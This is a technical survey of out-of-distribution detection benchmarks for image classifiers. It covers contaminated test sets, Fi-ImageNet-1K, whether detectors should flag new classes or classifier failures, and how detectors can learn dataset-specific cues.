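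Non-experts can recognize some of the difficult classes. The same detector, a pretrained vision transformer with the Mahalanobis score, accepted 84% of the donuts, which the network tended to confuse with bagels, and 73% of the chicken quesadillas, which it tended to confuse with burritos. It accepted none of the gramophones or California pitcher plants. Its average acceptance rate over the 64 classes was 27.5%, but few classes had rates close to that. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the error rate for each class.

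The Mahalanobis score's success on NINCO also depended on the network. With the pretrained transformer, its error rate was about half of MSP's, which averaged 51.9%. With a ResNet-50, its error rate was 85.9%, worse than MSP's 72.4%.

### Error rates in 2026

In September 2026, Rozumnyi and colleagues compared the original test sets with the cleaned samples, using the large transformer EVA02-L. The table shows the lowest FPR@95 that any of their 21 scores achieved on each set.

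| OOD test set | FPR@95, full set | FPR@95, cleaned sample | Images in cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2% | 0.5% | 383 |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% | 4.3% | 368 |
| 360OpenSet | 11.9% | 7.2% | 236 |
| COOD | 13.8% | 9.0% | 212 |
| ImageNet-O | 18.0% | 12.3% | 309 |
| Textures | 21.2% | 9.7% | 288 |
| Places | 25.3% | 9.2% | 153 |
| SSB-easy | 30.0% | 7.3% | 151 |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% | 24.0% | 208 |
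| Species | 40.2% | 15.1% | 172 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 48.2% | 35.7% | 235 |

The best error rate was 12.2% on the 2,715 cleaned images combined, 16.9% on NINCO and 18.8% on ImageNet-OOD. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, who created ImageNet-OOD, also checked their images for known classes.

Much of the apparent difficulty of the older sets came from contamination. The full Textures set looks harder than NINCO, but its cleaned sample is easier. SSB-easy looks almost as hard as SSB-hard until cleaning lowers the error rate on it to 7.3%, making it the easier of the two.

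These figures are optimistic because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best score for each set after seeing the results, whereas a user has to choose one score in advance. The best score also sometimes differed between the full set and its cleaned sample, so some of the changes in the table are not due to cleaning alone.

### What a perfect detector would score

Contamination puts a limit on how low FPR@95 should go. If p is the share of contaminated images, a the share of those that a detector accepts, and e the share of genuine outliers that it accepts, then

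FPR@95 = p·a + (1 − p)·e

Neither paper makes the following calculation, but it needs only their published figures. A perfect detector would reject every genuine outlier, so e = 0. Suppose it also accepted contaminated images as often as ordinary ID images, so a = 95%. Its FPR@95 would be

Textures: 0.256 × 95% = 24.3%

ImageNet-O: 0.202 × 95% = 19.2%

EVA02-L's results, 21.2% and 18.0%, are lower than those of this supposedly perfect detector, even though EVA02-L still accepts about a tenth of the outliers in the cleaned samples. It must therefore be rejecting many of the contaminated images.

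The same formula gives an estimate of how many. For Textures, e is 9.7%, so

a = (21.2% − 0.744 × 9.7%) / 0.256 = 55%

The table gives this estimate for the three sets where the same score was best before and after cleaning. It omits the iNaturalist plants because they have too few contaminated images.

| OOD test set | Contaminated share | FPR@95, full set | FPR@95, cleaned sample | Implied acceptance of contaminated images |
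|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 25.6% | 21.2% | 9.7% | 55% |
| ImageNet-O | 20.2% | 18.0% | 12.3% | 41% |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 32.1% | 48.2% | 35.7% | 75% |

These estimates are rough because both the contaminated share and the cleaned error rate come from samples of at most 400 images. The results for Textures and ImageNet-O have a margin of error of roughly 13 to 16 points, but both are still far below 95%, probably because a known object in the background or partly out of view affects the score less than the main subject of an ordinary ID image does. ImageNet-1K-OOD includes whole classes of known animals, such as bobwhite quail and king vultures, which may be why the detector accepts its contaminated images more often.

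By these estimates, known objects appear in about two thirds of the Textures images that EVA02-L accepted and nearly half of the ImageNet-O images it accepted. A network that is better at detecting known objects in the background could have a higher error rate on the full Textures set yet reject genuine outliers more reliably. With known objects in so many of the accepted images, a small improvement on either full set is no longer good evidence of a better detector.

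### Unknown objects inside ImageNet

The ID images in these tests have the opposite fault. Volkov and colleagues found that about 12% of the labels in ImageNet-1K's validation set are wrong and that 3.8% of its 50,000 images show no known class. In principle, the images with no known class make the threshold too lenient. A perfect detector would give them the lowest scores, so a threshold that rejects 5% of the supposed ID images would reject only about 1% of the real ones. The practical effect is small, because current detectors accept most of the images with no known class.

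Rozumnyi and colleagues drew the candidates for Fi-ImageNet-1K, their set of 655 mislabelled validation images, from this relabelling project. Their annotators had each image's original label and a description by the language model GPT-5.4, as well as the image searches and comparisons described earlier. Two people judged every image separately, and a third joined them to settle disagreements. An image qualified only if they agreed on a specific class outside ImageNet-1K and saw no object from a known class anywhere in it.

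The new annotators found a known class in 962 of the 2,597 candidates, including 197 (42%) of the 474 that the relabelling project had marked as definitely showing none. The project's annotators missed these 197 even though they had trained for the task and had suggestions from image-recognition models, so a quick look at a test set is unlikely to find all the contamination.

The 655 images cover 522 different things, and 58% show animals. In 358 of them, the object is closely related to the class on its original label, such as a black-footed cat labelled as a lynx or a diesel locomotive labelled as an electric one. Other mistakes are stranger, such as one image of a cloudy sky labelled "wool".

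Detectors did badly on this set. Rozumnyi and colleagues tested 30 classifiers with all 21 scores, and the lowest FPR@95 among these combinations was 64.4%. Detectors that compare images with text got as low as 51%. The 64.4% came from DINOv3-7B, a very large network trained without labels, to which they added a final layer trained on ImageNet-1K. The score was a variant of Mahalanobis that scales feature vectors to length 1 and subtracts the distance to the mean of all training images from the distance to the nearest class.

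Progress on other test sets has barely carried over to Fi-ImageNet-1K. Between ResNet-50 and EVA02-L, the best error rate fell by 72% on NINCO but by only 19% on Fi-ImageNet-1K, from 80.2% to 65.0%. The margin of error with 655 images is below 4 points, so the set's small size doesn't explain the difference. But the set is too small to reliably rank the top scores, which are often less than 3 points apart.

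### Whether Fi-ImageNet-1K is too hard

The 655 images in Fi-ImageNet-1K are all ones that human labellers wrongly accepted. ImageNet's creators gathered candidate images from the web and had labellers confirm that each one showed the intended class, so unrelated objects entered the dataset only when labellers made a mistake. Similarly, ImageNet-O contains only images that a ResNet-50 mistook for known classes. If people and networks tend to make the same mistakes, detectors will do worse on Fi-ImageNet-1K than on unfamiliar objects in general.

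The training data may add to the difficulty. ImageNet's training images went through a similar process, so they probably include some diesel locomotives labelled as electric ones. Diesel locomotives aren't an unseen class for a classifier trained on those labels, because it has been trained to accept them. The 655 images are 1.3% of the validation set, and the same share of the 1.2 million training images would be about 16,000.

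That number is speculative. Volkov and colleagues make no claims about the training set, and earlier work found that its images differ somewhat from those in the validation set. The survey *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) describes an automated check in which models predicted the labels of training images they hadn't been trained on. About 90% of the predictions matched the existing labels. The other 10% are not necessarily all labelling errors, because the model may be wrong or the image may show several classes. A match doesn't prove that a label is right either, because a model trained on many mislabelled locomotives would repeat the mistake.

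But mislabelled training images can't be the whole explanation, because vision-language models also did poorly, and they can classify images without training on ImageNet-1K's labels. Across eight such models, the MCM score accepted an average of 79.7% of Fi-ImageNet-1K and 60.9% of NINCO. Close relatives of known classes aren't the whole explanation either, since MCM accepted 75.6% of the other images.

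Some of the test's difficulty may be a strength, because its OOD images come from the same collection as the ID images and a detector gets little help from differences in style, resolution or camera. Rozumnyi and colleagues acknowledge that a shared origin doesn't remove all of these differences, but fewer remain than in most test sets.

ImageNet's labellers correctly rejected other candidates from the same web searches. Testing detectors on those images would help to separate these explanations, if copies still exist. If detectors rejected them easily, human error would explain most of the difficulty of Fi-ImageNet-1K. If detectors accepted them nearly as often as the 655 images, the shared source would be the more likely cause, and the lower error rates on other test sets would look too optimistic. Without that comparison, the 64.4% error rate, measured on look-alikes that people had already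 mistaken for known classes, can't be assumed to hold for unfamiliar objects in general.

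## Telling a new class from a new kind of image

Removing known classes from an OOD test set does not settle what a detector should do with a known object that looks unfamiliar. If dogs are a known class, a blurred photograph of a dog may still look less like the training images than a sharp photograph of an unknown animal. Researchers disagree about whether a detector should flag the blurred photograph, and the answer affects which detectors count as good.

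### The case for flagging only new classes

Ahmed and Courville argue that a detector should flag new classes and ignore changes of camera or compression. Their argument has four steps:

1. The task determines which differences between images matter. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies scenes, but a system that recognises objects should simply label it a bed.
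2. A classifier should give the same answer when only irrelevant properties change. Asking it to be less certain about a familiar object in an unusual setting amounts to asking for a biased classifier.
3. New classes need a different response. If a wildlife-monitoring tool receives a photograph of an unknown species, it should ask an expert instead of choosing a known one.
4. OOD detection is therefore worthwhile only for changes that matter to the task. For object recognition, these are new classes.

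Ahmed and Courville add that OOD detection is too broad to be meaningful until someone specifies the task. If a test changes relevant and irrelevant properties together, detectors may improve on it only by getting better at recognising the quirks of particular datasets.

The second step is the easiest to dispute because it describes how a classifier should behave, and real classifiers often fail on blurred or badly lit photographs. Ignoring the blur is safe only if the classifier still recognises the object.

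### The case for flagging failures

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) argues that expecting failures only from new classes is unrealistic in most applications. Failure detection therefore counts an image as ID if the classifier labels it correctly and as OOD if it doesn't, whatever the cause. *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection From a Human-Centric Perspective* (2022) similarly proposes rejecting any image for which the model's prediction differs from what a person would expect.

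The table shows what each view implies for four cases.

| Image | Classifier's label | Flag new classes | Flag failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp photo of a dog | Dog | Accept | Accept |
| Blurred photo of a dog | Dog | Accept | Accept |
| Blurred photo of a dog | Sheep | Accept | Reject |
| Photo of an unknown animal | Any | Reject | Reject |

The two views differ only on the dog that the classifier mislabels as a sheep. Under both, a detector earns no credit for rejecting a blurred dog that the classifier labels correctly. Under failure detection, however, the same photograph can be ID for one classifier and OOD for another, so the test set needs separate ID and OOD labels for each network.

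The field has studied both misclassified and out-of-distribution images from the start. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting them as two related tasks and tested MSP on each. *Unified Out Of Distribution Detection* (2023) points out that the usual OOD test implicitly assumes that the classifier labels every accepted ID image correctly.

The choice also depends on what happens after a rejection. A new class may call for more data and another label, while a change in lighting may only require an adjustment to the network. *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task* (2026) tested whether standard scores can distinguish the two. With five CIFAR-10 classes known, the scores separated batches containing new classes from ordinary batches with an AUROC of 94% to 100%. They separated new classes from known classes with altered brightness or colour with an AUROC of only 50% to 57%.

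A single score may be the wrong output for telling a new class from a new kind of image. *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (2023) derives the best strategies for a system that can decline to predict, and contrasts them with existing detectors, which output one uncertainty score.

### Building ImageNet-OOD

Yang and colleagues built ImageNet-OOD to find out which kind of change detectors respond to. To keep the image source constant, they took its images from ImageNet-21K, as ImageNet-O's creators had, and removed doubtful classes in four steps:

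1. They removed the ImageNet-1K classes and every class above or below them in the WordNet tree. "Frozen dessert" had to go because it includes ice cream.
2. They removed all living things, because WordNet links them inconsistently. "Herbivore" is neither above nor below "cattle" in the tree, but its images include cattle.
3. They widened each known class to the broadest category that would still separate it from the others, and removed anything inside that category. This deals with cases like the cat that a classifier of dogs and vehicles might treat as an unfamiliar dog.
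4. They spent 20 hours choosing classes that people could tell apart from the known ones, and another 6 hours removing mislabelled images. Violas look like violins, for example, and nearly every picture of an Aqualung shows a scuba diver, which is a known class.

The result has 31,807 images from 637 classes, ranging from fried eggs to capacitors.

### Results over 13 networks

Yang and colleagues tested nine scores on 13 convolutional networks trained on ImageNet-1K. The table shows average AUROC. The first two result columns use ordinary ImageNet photographs as the ID set. The last two use known classes in a new style, either the artistic renderings in ImageNet-R or the drawings in ImageNet-Sketch. Max-Cosine is another score computed from the logits, and ReAct caps unusually large feature values before scoring.

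| Score | Photos vs OpenImage-O | Photos vs ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R vs ImageNet-OOD | Sketches vs ImageNet-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6% | 79.8% | 48.0% | 46.4% |
| Maximum logit | 87.9% | 80.5% | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 79.9% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Max-Cosine | 85.8% | 80.7% | 36.3% | 38.0% |
| ViM | 88.9% | 79.8% | 35.9% | 31.8% |
| ASH-B | 90.1% | 79.5% | 46.2% | 41.8% |
| ReAct | 82.7% | 63.4% | 35.0% | 36.9% |
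| Mahalanobis | 76.0% | 64.8% | 37.8% | 30.7% |
| Nearest neighbour | 76.0% | 59.3% | 36.9% | 26.3% |

ASH-B, a version of ASH, beat MSP by 5.5 points on OpenImage-O but fell 0.3 points below it on ImageNet-OOD. ViM led MSP by 4.3 points on OpenImage-O but had no lead on ImageNet-OOD. Max-Cosine had the largest gain over MSP on ImageNet-OOD, at only 0.9 points. If the newer scores were better at detecting new classes in general, they should have kept more of their lead on ImageNet-OOD.

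This comparison can't prove that the image source was responsible, because OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD also contain different classes. The last two columns are more direct evidence. A detector of new classes should give a sketch of a known object a higher score than a photograph of an unknown one. With every scoring method, a random photograph of an unknown object outscored a random sketch of a known one more than half the time. This happened 54% of the time with MSP and more often with the newer methods, including 68% of the time with ViM.

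This may be acceptable to someone who wants to flag failures, since the classifiers presumably mislabelled many of the sketches. Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the test, counting every misclassified image as OOD. MSP then performed best in all five comparisons. On sketches against ImageNet-OOD, its AUROC was 76.8%, compared with 64.7% for ViM.

Which of two detectors ranks higher can also depend on the goal, even on the same images. On ordinary photographs against ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit beat MSP by 0.7 points at detecting new classes but lost by 2.8 points at detecting failures. Yang and colleagues found that the two scores ranked the ImageNet-OOD images almost identically. The maximum logit's small lead came from giving higher scores to known objects that the classifier had mislabelled.

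For example, suppose a classifier mislabels a fifth of the ID images, and a new score improves the AUROC for that fifth by 3.5 points without changing anything else. The overall AUROC for new classes rises by 0.2 × 3.5 = 0.7 points. A failure test counts the same change as a loss, because in that test the detector should reject misclassified images. *A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2024) also reports that existing methods have an overlooked weakness in separating misclassified ID images from OOD images.

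### Matched distances, a zoomed ostrich and untrained networks

ImageNet-R might be easier to detect than ImageNet-OOD simply because its images look less like ImageNet photographs. To test this, Yang and colleagues measured each image's distance to the nearest ImageNet-1K image, using features from a network trained without labels on a different dataset. They divided both test sets into 100 groups of images at similar distances and computed each group's AUROC with an ImageNet-1K classifier.

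At similar distances, ViM, ReAct and the energy score still detected the artistic renderings of known classes better than the photographs of new ones. This is evidence against overall visual distance explaining the difference, but only to the extent that one network's features capture that distance. Yang and colleagues also fitted a line to each dataset and found that the 95% confidence intervals of the intercepts did not overlap. The intercept is the predicted AUROC at a distance of zero, so this test doesn't measure the gap at other distances if the lines have different slopes.

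The second experiment changed a single image. An ImageNet photograph of an ostrich originally outscored more than 99% of ImageNet-OOD under MSP and three newer scores. Yang and colleagues then zoomed in on it. The classifier still recognised the ostrich with 98% confidence, but the share of ImageNet-OOD images that it outscored fell:

| Score | Share outscored after zooming |
|---|---|
| MSP | 95.3% |
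| Energy | 83.7% |
| ViM | 61.6% |
| ReAct | 61.4% |

The image still shows an ostrich and the classifier still labels it as one, so neither a new class nor a wrong label can explain the fall in scores. Under both views, the scores therefore moved in the wrong direction. One chosen photograph can't show how often this happens.

For the third experiment, Yang and colleagues used five ResNet-50 networks with random weights. An untrained network has learned no classes, so a detector built on it should do no better than chance. On ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 50%. But the detectors scored severely blurred photographs of known classes as more OOD than clean photographs, with an AUROC above 50%. They scored noisy photographs as more in-distribution than clean ones, with an AUROC below 50%.

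Some sensitivity to blur must therefore come from how the network and score process pixels, rather than from training on the classes. This doesn't prove that trained networks use the same clue. The result near 50% on ImageNet-OOD suggests that its images don't differ from ImageNet-1K's in the simple properties that untrained networks respond to. Running OpenImage-O through the same networks would help check whether the source of its images gives detectors such a clue.

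### The same scores in open-set recognition

Open-set recognition has nearly the same goal as OOD detection, but its tests usually split the classes of one dataset into known and unknown. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han ran methods from each field on the other's tests. Methods that did well on one field's tests usually did well on the other's. With a CIFAR-10 classifier, for example, the energy score slightly beat MSP on six OOD datasets (94.5% against 93.4%) and on four open-set tests (90.3% against 88.9%).

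They then tested the two kinds of change separately on a larger scale. The table shows AUROC for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. ImageNet-C contains images of known classes with added noise, blur and other damage, and the two SSB sets contain new classes.

| Score | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | SSB-easy | SSB-hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 64.6% | 80.5% | 80.2% | 75.0% |
| Maximum logit | 67.9% | 86.7% | 80.3% | 75.1% |
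| Energy | 68.1% | 87.0% | 79.8% | 75.0% |

Wang, Vaze and Han recommend the maximum logit and energy scores as the most reliable, but these scores' advantage over MSP comes almost entirely from known classes in an altered form. On new classes, the three scores are practically tied, much as they were on ImageNet-OOD. Wang, Vaze and Han count this as success because they want detectors for both kinds of change, but it isn't progress by Ahmed and Courville's standard. Contamination in the SSB sets may hide some real differences, but it can't explain the similar result on ImageNet-OOD, whose creators removed known classes.

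Wang, Vaze and Han also propose a compromise called outlier-aware accuracy. A detector gets credit for accepting an image that the classifier labels correctly, even if its style is new, and for rejecting an image that the classifier can't label correctly. Averaged over thresholds, MSP scored 66.1%, the maximum logit 65.8% and energy 65.5%. The differences are small, but MSP again does best when the classifier's own mistakes count.

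Small changes in training can matter more than the choice of score. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) notes that the effect of modern training techniques on post-hoc detection has received little attention. When Wang, Vaze and Han trained the CIFAR-10 network with Mixup, which blends pairs of images, accuracy rose from 95.5% to 95.8%. But average AUROC on the six OOD datasets fell from 94.5% to 83.5% for the energy score and from 93.4% to 87.8% for MSP. An average over 13 networks can therefore hide which score works best for a particular network.

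The layer at which activations differ is one clue to whether the class or the kind of image is new. Images from held-out CIFAR-10 classes produced much the same early-layer activations as known classes and differed only in later layers. SVHN's house numbers differed strongly in the early layers, and some datasets of this kind became more similar to CIFAR-10 in later layers. This fits the role of early layers, which respond to edges and textures that vary with the image source.

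### How the class list limits detection

Whether a difference counts as semantic depends on the classes that a network has learned to separate. Long, Zhang and colleagues, in *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space*, make this precise for a linear classifier. If μ₁ to μₖ are the average inputs of the k training classes, the semantic difference space is the set of directions that can be built from the differences between them:

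S = span{μ₁ − μ₂, …, μₖ₋₁ − μₖ}

Under their assumptions, a fully trained linear classifier ignores every direction outside S. A new class that differs from a known one only in those directions produces the same outputs, so no score computed from the outputs can detect it.

Long and colleagues demonstrated this with four artificial classes in four dimensions. The classes differed in the first two dimensions and were identical in the other two. Moving a new class 5.7 standard deviations away from a known one in the last two dimensions left MSP at chance, with an AUROC of 50.5%. Moving it 2 standard deviations in one of the first two raised AUROC to 78.4%. A score that measured distance in the original inputs could have detected the shift in the last two dimensions, because the inputs still contained it. Long and colleagues' version of the theorem for non-linear networks also requires strong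 assumptions, so the evidence from real images matters more.

One such test used the dog breeds in ImageNet. One classifier learned 100 breeds as separate classes, and another learned them as a single class, "dog", alongside 99 other classes. On 26 unfamiliar breeds, MSP had an AUROC of 74.0% with the first classifier and 51.4% with the second. Training did not require the second classifier to distinguish breeds, and accepting a new breed as a dog was correct under the class-based definition.

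The breed classifier was also better at rejecting objects other than dogs, with an AUROC of 95.2% compared with 81.1%. It had never learned about such objects, but they lacked the features that distinguish breeds. Long and colleagues think this explains why detectors do so well on far-OOD tests.

They also trained classifiers to recognise objects in five of DomainNet's styles and tested them on known objects in the sixth. The table shows the results for three choices of the new style.

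| New style | Classifier's accuracy in that style | MSP, AUROC | Nearest neighbour, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick drawings | 14.5% | 80.4% | 88.0% |
| Infographics | 21.9% | 76.2% | 82.7% |
| Clip art | 61.7% | 53.0% | 73.7% |

MSP detected a new style mainly when the classifier failed on it, which is what a failure detector is meant to do. The nearest-neighbour score also flagged clip art fairly often, although the classifier named most of those objects correctly. Three styles are too few to establish a general rule, but they show how two scores can respond to the same change for different reasons.

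### Tests that are too easy or unsolvable

Long and colleagues used a linear probe, similar to Balachandran's supervised separation, to judge whether existing tests are reasonable. They trained the probe on an ImageNet-1K classifier's features, using half of each OOD dataset and an equal number of ID images, then tested it on other images. The table compares the probe's AUROC with that of the best of ten ordinary scores. ImageNet-V2 is a newly collected test set with the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet-1K.

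| Test set | Best ordinary score | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 97.9% | 99.8% |
| Textures | 97.5% | 99.3% |
| OpenImage-O | 93.8% | 97.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 88.5% | 96.4% |
| ImageNet-C | 86.2% | 98.7% |
| NINCO | 85.2% | 93.6% |
| SSB-hard | 77.2% | 96.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 58.9% | 66.5% |

They conclude that iNaturalist and Textures are now so easy that they no longer distinguish between strong detectors, though they are still useful as basic checks. ImageNet-V2 is at the other extreme, since even a rule fitted on its images can hardly separate them from ImageNet's. Its images also show known classes, so a detector of new classes should not reject them.

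SSB-hard has the largest gap between the probe and the best ordinary score, so Long and colleagues consider it the most promising target for research. Contamination offers a less encouraging explanation. Bitterwolf and colleagues found known classes in 41.6% of its images. If a perfect detector of new classes scored those images like ordinary ID images, it would rank them correctly only half the time, and its AUROC would be

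0.584 × 100% + 0.416 × 50% = 79.2%

The best ordinary score is already at 77.2%. The real ceiling is probably somewhat higher than 79.2%, because a known object tends to get a lower score in the background than in the foreground. But the probe's 96.8% is so far above 79.2% that it must also separate many SSB-hard images of known classes from ImageNet's images of known classes. The ImageNet-C results support this, since the probe reached 98.7% there even though ImageNet-C has no new classes. High separability shows that two sets of images differ in the network's features, but not necessarily because their classes differ.

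### Whether classifiers answer the wrong question

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, go further and reject the whole approach of detecting OOD images with a classifier trained only on ID classes. Such a classifier learns whatever separates its classes. A feature-based score measures whether an image's features are far from the training features, and a logit-based score measures whether the classifier is unsure which label to choose, but neither measures whether the image came from a different distribution.

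Dietterich and Guyer's familiarity hypothesis anticipated this idea. According to *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023), the hypothesis is that detectors respond to the absence of familiar features and don't recognise new ones. A detector can therefore treat an occluded dog as novel because some of the dog's familiar features are missing.

Li and colleagues show that a network may not learn the features it would need to tell a new class from the classes it was trained on. They trained a classifier on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it labelled with 95% accuracy, and then gave it images of dogs. The classifier's features for cats and dogs overlapped almost completely, and the Mahalanobis score detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 53.7%.

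To measure the same problem in larger networks, they fitted a linear rule to separate ID from OOD features, much as Long and colleagues did. They call whatever this "oracle" can't separate "irreducible" error, meaning that no feature-based score could remove it. For ImageNet-OOD, this error was still above 5% with a very large version of DINOv2. "Irreducible" is too strong, because a non-linear rule might find differences that a linear one misses.

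Even if the features contain the right information, a detector may not use the directions that carry it. Li and colleagues reduced the features to the few directions along which the combined ID and OOD images varied most, choosing the number of directions that worked best. This raised the Mahalanobis score's AUROC by more than 10 points on average. But with one vision transformer, the directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on Textures and iNaturalist. A developer who doesn't know what kind of OOD image to expect can't make this choice in advance.

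Logit-based scores have a different problem, since some ID images are more ambiguous than some OOD images. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several known classes, so a classifier can reasonably assign similar scores to several labels. Against these images, the logit-based scores detected ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. They did about as well as chance on the "striped" images in Textures, but this is weaker evidence because those images often show zebras, a known class.

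Li and colleagues also tested several proposed remedies. Adding an "unseen" class to the classifier helped only when the examples used to train that class resembled the OOD images used later. A network trained with keyboards and porcupines as known classes and cups and skyscrapers as unseen examples recognised bottles and cans as OOD, but not hamsters and mice. Outlier Exposure improved detection on most tests with new classes but lowered accuracy by more than 10% on known classes that looked different, which is a serious drawback for anyone who accepts Ahmed and Courville's second step.

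### When unusual features do indicate a new class

By Bayes' rule, the odds that an image x is OOD are

P(OOD | x) / P(ID | x) = [p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID)] × [P(OOD) / P(ID)]

A score that measures only how unusual an image is estimates p(x | ID) and leaves out p(x | OOD). It ranks images in the same order as the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x | ID) if that ratio rises whenever x becomes less typical of the training data, as it does when OOD images are spread evenly over the possible values of x.

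An example adapted from Li and colleagues shows how ranking by ID density alone can fall short. Suppose ID and OOD values are both normally distributed with variance 1, but the ID mean is 0 and the OOD mean is 2. A perfect model of the ID data gives −3 and 3 the same density. But −3 is even rarer among the OOD values, so it is almost certainly ID. Ranking by ID density still works fairly well, with an AUROC of 85.5%, but ranking by the ratio of ID to OOD density raises it to 92.1%.

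To use the ratio, someone has to specify p(x | OOD). If that distribution includes photographs from new cameras, a perfect detector will flag those too. So the question that Li and colleagues want detectors to answer is incomplete until someone settles the dispute about what to flag. They acknowledge part of this difficulty, saying that examples of "anything else" must represent the images that will arrive later, which is often unrealistic. In *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, Zhang and Wischik also defend the likelihood ratio as a principled method, and interpret several existing corrections as attempts to provide a stand-in for the missing OOD distribution.

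With classifier features, the two questions are most nearly the same when training has made the network learn what distinguishes the new class and the image source stays the same. Long and colleagues' classifier of individual dog breeds roughly met both conditions, and MSP detected new breeds far better than chance. The classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks did not meet the first condition. The zoomed ostrich shows that a change in appearance can produce a misleading score even when the class is familiar.

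Few papers seem to reply directly to Li and colleagues. Balachandran treats their argument as complementary to the leak diagnostic. In 19 tests without leaks, a supervised linear rule separated ID from OOD examples with an AUROC of 87% to 100%, but no unsupervised detector matched it. The information needed to separate them was usually present, so the main obstacle was finding it without OOD examples. But on the scanned memos, once Balachandran had removed them from training, an ordinary Mahalanobis score came within five points of the supervised rule.

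Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) suggest in *COSTARR* that small weights in a trained classifier suppress features that would help to distinguish known from unknown classes. Their detector compares the features before and after this suppression, and it improved open-set recognition across several network designs. Such a method can recover only information that the network has learned and its last layer discards.

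Features from a more broadly trained network might fill that gap. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) tested this on eight classifiers, each trained on images from a single domain. The paper applied a Mahalanobis score to features from DINOv2, which was trained on many kinds of image. This method accepted only 1.1% of images from other domains as in-distribution, but it accepted 81.2% of OOD images from the same domain.

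## Detectors that learn to recognise the test dataset

Long and colleagues found that a linear rule fitted on examples from an OOD dataset could usually separate that dataset from ImageNet almost perfectly. Such a rule may have learned what distinguishes unfamiliar objects from familiar ones, or only what that dataset looks like. A rule that only recognises Textures images doesn't help a detector reject an unknown animal, and testing on more images from Textures won't reveal this limitation.

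### Naming the dataset an image came from

Image datasets are surprisingly easy to tell apart. Torralba and Efros (2011) showed this in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* with a game called "Name That Dataset". They trained a linear classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 popular datasets, then tested whether it could name the source of new images. It was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing, and its accuracy was still rising as they added training images.

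Part of this success comes from subject matter, since some of the datasets mostly contain scenes and others single objects. Torralba and Efros therefore repeated the test using only cropped pictures of cars from five datasets. Accuracy was 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. Caltech-101 mostly shows cars from the side, ImageNet has many racing cars, and small objects often hide part of the car in LabelMe. Every picture showed a car, so a detector could tell these datasets apart without recognising an unseen class.

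Larger and more varied datasets haven't removed the problem. Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, trained a network on a million images each from YFCC (Flickr photographs), CC and DataComp (both from the wider web). The network identified the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty volunteers with a background in machine learning averaged 45.4%, although they could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked. As a control, Liu and He drew three random samples from YFCC and treated them as separate datasets. Accuracy on new images was then at chance, so the real datasets must differ systematically.

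Another of their experiments is closer to OOD detection. They took a network trained on ImageNet without labels, froze it, and trained only a linear layer to identify which dataset each image came from. Accuracy was still 76.2%, although the frozen network had not been trained on images from the three datasets. Its features already contained enough information to tell them apart. A detector fitted on the features of an existing classifier may rely on similar information.

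Researchers disagree about which clues the networks use. Liu and He blurred the images, added noise and changed the colours, and accuracy stayed above 75%. At 32 × 32 pixels, it was still 68.4%. They concluded that traces of compression or colour processing were not the main cause. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, reply that the original images differ in resolution, and that resizing them leaves traces that survive these changes. In their experiments, networks could do the task even on computer-generated images with no meaningful content.

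Saleknia and Sabokrou also grouped real images by their DINOv2 features, without using dataset labels. The groups matched the datasets hardly better than chance, which they take as evidence that the datasets differ little in content. That conclusion is a little too strong, because a grouping algorithm follows the largest differences between images, such as people versus landscapes. A dataset with somewhat more landscapes would not form its own group, but a classifier could still use the difference. *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (2024) describes such differences. YFCC leans towards outdoor scenes and people interacting, while DataComp has the fewest distinct objects per image.

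### Reacting to a new source and learning a particular one

A score computed without any OOD images, such as MSP on an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, can't have learned what SVHN looks like. It may still respond to the change of source, as several scores did with sketches and a zoomed photograph of an ostrich. In use, a detector that responds this way would wrongly reject known objects photographed with a new camera.

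A score fitted on SVHN images can learn features specific to SVHN, and it then typically fails by accepting unknown objects from other sources. Exposing this fault requires withholding the whole test dataset from the fitting. Testing known classes from a new source exposes the opposite fault, rejecting known objects because of their source.

Even a detection score with no fitted parameters may be indirectly tuned to popular test sets, because researchers tend to keep formulas that do well on them. But choosing among a few formulas gives a detector far less information about a dataset than fitting hundreds of parameters to its images.

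### How OOD images enter the fitting

ODIN has two constants, the temperature T and the size ε of the pixel shift. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN, chose them using OOD images. According to *Generalized ODIN*, that paper chose a separate ε for each OOD dataset by trying 21 values on a validation set that was half ID and half OOD. *Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2017) also tuned ODIN, trying five temperatures from 1 to 1,000. Ahmed and Courville object to choosing constants separately for each OOD dataset because they assume that a detector's developers have no examples of the anomalies it will encounter.

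The temperature offers less freedom than its wide range suggests. When T is large, exp(fₖ/T) is close to 1 + fₖ/T. With K classes and an average logit of f̄(x), this gives

maxₖ pₖ(x; T) ≈ 1/K + (maxₖ fₖ(x) − f̄(x)) / (K · T)

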